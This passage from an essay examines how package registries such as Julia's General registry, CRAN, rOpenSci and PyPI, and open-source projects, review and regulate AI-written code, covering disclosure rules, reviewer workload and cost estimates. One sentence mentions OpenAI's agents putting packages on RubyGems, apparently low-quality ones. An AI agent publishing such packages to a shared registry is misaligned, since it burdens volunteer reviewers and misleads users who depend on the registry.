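Supporters of a guideline replied that judging quality takes the most effort. Reviewers have learned to recognise the mistakes people make, and that skill works badly on AI-written code. Their argument seems the better one for a registry run by volunteers. A guideline against vibe-coding lets a reviewer raise a doubt in one sentence, and the author then has to show that somebody understands the package. Goerz pointed out that an author can still say he double-checked everything and stands by the result.

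The discussion ended with a draft guideline from Goerz, which the registry later adopted. It allows authors to use AI to write code, but a person must review and understand the code and take responsibility for it. The draft also dealt with chatbot replies to reviewers. When somebody asked how a new package related to some existing ones, its author had pasted the question into Claude and posted several thousand words of the answer, which showed no grasp of the subject.

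The guideline is stricter about READMEs than about code. A participant in *I don't want to read LLM output*, a later discussion on the same forum, said that an AI-generated README is mostly against the guideline. That makes sense when a reviewer looks for ten seconds and sees mostly the README.

### The 2026 debate over compulsory disclosure

The subject came up again after the announcement of Tachikoma, a Julia package whose author had relied heavily on AI. In *Policies around registering AI-created packages in General?* (2026), a user, Mikhail Kagalenko, proposed that every package containing AI output should carry a banner, like the labels on genetically modified food. Kagalenko argued that some people object to such code on principle and should be able to recognise it at a glance.

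Goerz thought that asking for code no language model had touched was not realistic, useful or enforceable. He expected that soon no actively developed package would qualify. Kagalenko replied that most people would respect a disclosure rule, that those who ignored it would probably be sloppy and easy to spot, and that no law is fully enforced.

Kagalenko's reply answers the objection about enforcement quite well, but not the one about usefulness. A banner that appears on 95 of 100 packages helps only the people who want one of the other five. It also puts an author who asked a chatbot to fix her spelling in the same group as one who read none of the code. For example, the maintainer of PrettyTables, a package for printing tables, asked whether the whole package needed a "vibe-coded" badge after another developer used AI to add a feature that users had wanted for years.

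A scale would be more informative than a banner. One participant suggested five levels, from A for no AI contribution to E for projects that allow vibe-coding. Another objected that code rated A can be worse than code rated E. The proposer agreed, but still wanted to know the level because he would not trust a fully vibe-coded package to work. Users most want to know about level E, but in Julia's registry, an author who honestly chose it for a vibe-coded package would be admitting to a breach of the guideline. Authors would therefore have more reason to hide that level than any other.

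Some participants thought the registry should not ask for disclosure at all. They pointed out that open-source licences disclaim all liability and that many human-written packages in the registry are broken or abandoned. Defenders of the registry answered that an author who registers a package takes a name from the community and owes it a working package in return. Goerz did not expect the registry to require disclosure, so it remains voluntary.

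### How breaches come to light

The registry relies on human reviewers, who flag a registration and link to the guideline when they see what Goerz called "obvious and egregious slop". Goerz preferred this to an automatic detector because authors already game the automatic name check, sometimes replacing a good name with a worse one just to pass.

This method catches careless authors, but somebody who vibe-codes a package, deletes the emojis and writes a short README by hand will probably get through. There appears to be no published count of packages refused under the guideline. A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that few authors break the rule or that most violators hide it well.

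Heavy use of AI does not by itself cause trouble. Tachikoma passed its three-day waiting period without comment, and Goerz said repeatedly that it met the guidelines. Tachikoma's author reported a median response time of 3.8 hours to problems users raised, so someone was clearly maintaining the package.

Later versions get much less attention. One participant estimated from a quick look that new versions outnumber new packages by at least 100 to 1, far too many for anyone to check. The publisher of plaindates could register a version she had read closely and let an agent rewrite it the following week, and the new code would be available 15 minutes after she submitted it. If somebody discovered the rewrite, the registry could stop installers from choosing a badly broken version, but it does not normally delete packages.

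Registration is also a poor guarantee that a package works. In the 2026 discussion, one participant said that about half of packages pass their own tests on Julia's development version. Many of the failures may come from changes in that version, and many of the packages are older than AI assistants. The figure reflects upkeep more than AI, but a ten-second check at registration evidently can't keep packages working.

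### CRAN's mix of software and people

CRAN, the main registry for the statistical language R, checks packages more thoroughly. Submissions go through automated tests, and R Observatory's *Queue Stages* describes a separate queue in which people inspect first-time submissions. Review can take a few days to several weeks.

The CRAN team's *Changes on CRAN* (Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis, 2025) reports 7,066 submissions from October to December 2025, most of them presumably updates to existing packages. Processing them took 11,187 actions, such as moving a submission to another queue. People performed 25% of these actions, or about 31 a day, and software performed the rest. Hornik and colleagues reported the same split for the previous quarter, which had 7,923 submissions.

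The share of submissions that involved a person was higher than 25%, because one submission can go through many automatic steps and a single manual one. The table shows the final decisions for the last quarter of 2025.

| How CRAN reached the decision | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Software handled every step | 2,099 (30.7%) | 2,132 (31.2%) |
| A person handled at least one step | 1,545 (22.6%) | 1,066 (15.6%) |

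People took part in 38% of the decisions. CRAN rejected 47% of submissions, though many authors presumably fixed the problem and resubmitted. In the same quarter, software sent submissions to the newcomer queue 1,643 times, while CRAN added 590 new packages and restored 158 archived ones. Unless many submissions were still waiting, many packages must have needed several attempts or never been accepted.

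Human review did not spare CRAN from the surge of 2026. R Works' *January 2026 Top 40 New CRAN Packages* (2026) counted 241 new packages from January that were still on CRAN in mid-February. The count was 323 for May, rose to 412 in R Works' *June 2026 Top 40 New CRAN Packages* (2026) and fell to 353 in R Works' *July 2026 Top 40 New CRAN Packages* (2026). From May to July, CRAN gained about 363 packages a month, almost twice as many as a year earlier, when the 590 packages averaged 197 a month. New packages on PyPI, which has no such review, slightly more than doubled.

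Joseph Rickert, who made these counts, picks 40 interesting new R packages each month. He writes in *New CRAN Packages* (2026) that this used to take about a day's pleasant work spread over a month and has become "a real hamster-on-the-wheel project". He guesses that it is now too easy to package some code and send it to CRAN, and he has the impression that most new packages contribute nothing. As evidence, he notes that 40 of May's 323 new packages had no README, no vignette (long-form documentation) and no link to a repository.

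Those 40 packages are 12% of the month's total. Rickert does not give the share for earlier years, so it may always have been that high, and he acknowledges that some packages are documented elsewhere, for example in a journal article. He also does not show that AI wrote any of the 40. But they do show that a package can pass CRAN's checks even if its documentation there doesn't explain to a newcomer what it is for. The CRAN policy quoted in the Julia debate covers which internal R functions a package may call, and a reviewer can enforce a rule like that without asking whether anybody needs the package.

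CRAN's figures don't rule out an effect of review on volume, because nobody knows how many packages would have been published without it. If submissions of new packages tripled while acceptances doubled, for example, review would be holding back more packages than before, even though the registry was still growing fast. CRAN's submission figures for mid-2026 would help settle this.

Review is still likely to become a weaker barrier. Fixing a rejected package used to take its author an evening, which discouraged people who cared little about their package. An AI assistant can read the rejection message, fix the problem and prepare a new submission in minutes, while the reviewer still needs just as long to check it again.

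### Peer review at rOpenSci

rOpenSci, a community of researchers who use R, reviews packages more like a scientific journal. Volunteer editors find volunteer reviewers, who discuss the design with the authors and suggest improvements. In rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), the editors explain that this worked because the authors had always put in more effort than the reviewers. With AI, a reviewer may think harder about a package than its author did, and rOpenSci does not want its volunteers to end up validating "largely AI-generated software".

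Since March 2026, every rOpenSci submission form has included a box for authors to tick if generative AI produced some of the material, and asks them to describe how they used it (rOpenSci, 2026). The policy also requires them to affirm that they have carefully reviewed everything the AI generated, although the box asks only about use. Editors may consider whether a package has had enough human input to be worth reviewing.

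Disclosure is more useful at rOpenSci than a banner would be in Julia's registry, because a reviewer is going to read the package anyway and can act on the details. In one of rOpenSci's examples, an author says they know little C and had a model write the C code, so a reviewer would examine the tests for that part more closely. The editors also see a risk that reviewers will skip sections they know are AI-written. rOpenSci warns that finding reviewers could take longer when a package made extensive use of AI, so disclosing it may put authors at a disadvantage.

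In late March 2026, rOpenSci listed 20 submissions, of which 15 were active or recently closed and five were on hold. PyPI receives that many new packages in about 35 minutes.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Many projects have written their own rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand.

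Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Most (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. The researchers' earlier study of 118 policies found that 78% were permissive, so there is no sign that popular projects are turning against AI.

These percentages cover only the 12% of the 2,000 repositories that had a policy. If the rest have no such requirement, fewer than one in ten popular projects require a high level of human involvement. The true share may be higher, since the search covered only certain files and some projects may have unwritten rules.

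Projects disagree about disclosure. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed AI use. The Python package requests tells contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of the code. A contributor who followed the requests rule when submitting code to Deno could have the pull request rejected.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has one of the clearest rules on human review. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) quotes the rule, under which contributors must "read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before they ask anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, are fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. According to Manita and Amari, they must answer without consulting the AI again.

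That last requirement makes the rule partly testable. A reviewer can't see whether a contributor read the code, but can ask why a function ignores the day-first setting and judge the answer. A contributor can paste the question into a chatbot but may give himself away, as the Julia author did when he tried this.

The test takes reviewers' time, which few policies protect. Manita and Amari scored six organisations from 0 to 5 on how well they deal with the burden on maintainers, and none scored above 2. Some projects save time by closing pull requests with little or no review. This accounted for almost half of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions that Hora and colleagues found in the policies.

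All these rules govern what outsiders may add to a project that already has a maintainer. They do not apply to someone who starts her own package. The publisher of plaindates would have to explain her code to get it into LLVM, but she can publish it on PyPI without explaining it to anyone.

### What it would cost to review every new PyPI package

PyPI now receives roughly 25,000 new packages a month. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 12,500 hours a month. A full-time reviewer works about 156 hours a month after holidays, so PyPI would need about 80 reviewers. If each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $8 million a year.

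The real number would probably be higher. If half of the packages failed their first review, roughly as at CRAN, and each of those was resubmitted once, PyPI would need another 40 reviewers. New versions of existing packages would add far more work. Half an hour is enough to read a few hundred lines of plaindates, but not a package with 8,000 lines. But a review requirement would put off some publishers, and software could reject the worst packages before a person saw them.

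A check like the one Goerz makes would take far less time. At ten seconds each, checking 25,000 packages a month would take 69 hours, less than half of one person's job. It would stop packages like those that OpenAI's agents put on RubyGems, but it would rarely find hidden code that steals passwords or a date error.

### Curated subsets

Reviewers could also read only some packages and mark those as checked. CRAN does something similar but weaker with its task views, which are guides that help people find packages for a particular field. At the end of 2025, 49 task views covered 5,003 packages, about 22% of CRAN. A listing does not mean that anyone has read the package's code.

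Some participants in the Julia debate wanted a stricter system, with a small curated registry alongside a large open one. Packages in the curated registry could depend only on each other, so a reviewed package could not pull in an unreviewed one. Others preferred tags inside the existing registry. In *Revoking packages*, another discussion on the forum, one participant suggested labels such as "JOSS reviewed", after a journal that reviews research software. Tags could reuse reviews that people are already doing.

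The main objection is the cost. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that Julia's maintainers aren't looking for more unpaid work and there is no money to pay them. PyPI might find it easier to raise money because so many companies depend on it. The essential part of the job is also fairly small, since the 0.1% of packages that matter most in the model by Tsakpinis and colleagues come to about 720. If each took 20 hours to read, eight people could read them all in a year, though they would then have to keep up with new releases.

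Such a subset would leave most of the 25,000 new packages each month unreviewed. It would protect users who installed packages only from it, and it would give an AI agent a simple rule for choosing dependencies. But legitimate new packages would have more trouble getting their first users.

### Waiting periods

Julia's three-day wait takes the registry almost no work and gives strangers a chance to object to a new package. On PyPI, the main weakness of such a wait would be that too few people would review the packages. About 2,500 new ones would arrive every three days, and nobody would look at most of them. Security researchers would scan them all, but they already do that, and they look for malware.

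Authors might also resent the delay, although three days is a small burden for a package meant to last for years. Julia's maintainers can approve an urgent package early, and often review it more strictly when they do. PyPI could not offer early approval to many people without hiring reviewers.

### Declarations by a named person

PyPI could instead ask each publisher to declare, under a real name, that they have read the code and can answer questions about it. This differs from disclosing the use of AI, because someone who wrote plaindates by hand and someone who had an AI write it and then spent a weekend checking it could both sign. Only a publisher who had read none of the code would have to either lie or not publish the package.

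Asking authors to declare that they have read their own code might also embarrass them less than asking them to disclose AI use. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*, which suggests labels in source files written in the OCaml language, reports that people hesitate to declare AI use for fear of being judged.

The obvious objection to requiring disclosure is that nobody could enforce it. Many publishers would tick the box without thinking, as they do with terms of service, and the worst ones would lie. Ada programmers discussed the same problem in *Disclosure of incorporation of LLM outputs in (e.g., Alire-indexed) projects*, where one participant favoured compulsory disclosure, doubted it could be enforced reliably and settled for an honour policy.

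Even if some publishers lied, a required declaration of human review might lead others to read code properly when they had meant to skim it. It would also give PyPI grounds to act against a publisher who had plainly lied, without having to prove that AI wrote the package.

PyPI could pick 1% of new packages at random and ask each publisher a question or two about the code. At half an hour per package, this would take 125 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Some publishers would have a chatbot answer for them, and some honest ones would never see the email, but PyPI would still learn roughly how many publishers can explain what they have uploaded, which nobody has measured so far.

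### The effect on newcomers

Human review tends to favour people whom the reviewers already know. Goerz says he treats packages from SciML, a respected group of Julia projects, "with a very light touch", but a beginner has no such reputation. Some projects even single out newcomers. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, closes new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated.

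Rules against AI can also exclude the people who benefit from it most. rOpenSci notes that AI tools may allow more people to contribute to open-source software. In the discussion about AI-written announcements, one participant warned that AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers several times as often as native speakers, and another said that AI helped them a lot with formal writing in English. But a physics teacher in the 2025 debate described a student whose flawless AI-written email made no sense, and who then explained the question perfectly well in a few sentences of broken English.

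Registries can reduce these harms by asking publishers to understand their code rather than to polish their submissions. Publishers can declare that they have read the code, whatever their level of English or experience. Julia's reviewers accept AI translation, and one said he didn't mind a comment coming from a model if he couldn't tell. Goerz has also condemned the harassment of people who use AI.

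Accepting contributions without restrictions can also hurt newcomers. PocketBase, an open-source database project, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI-generated spam. During that time, beginners couldn't submit code even if they had written and tested every line themselves.
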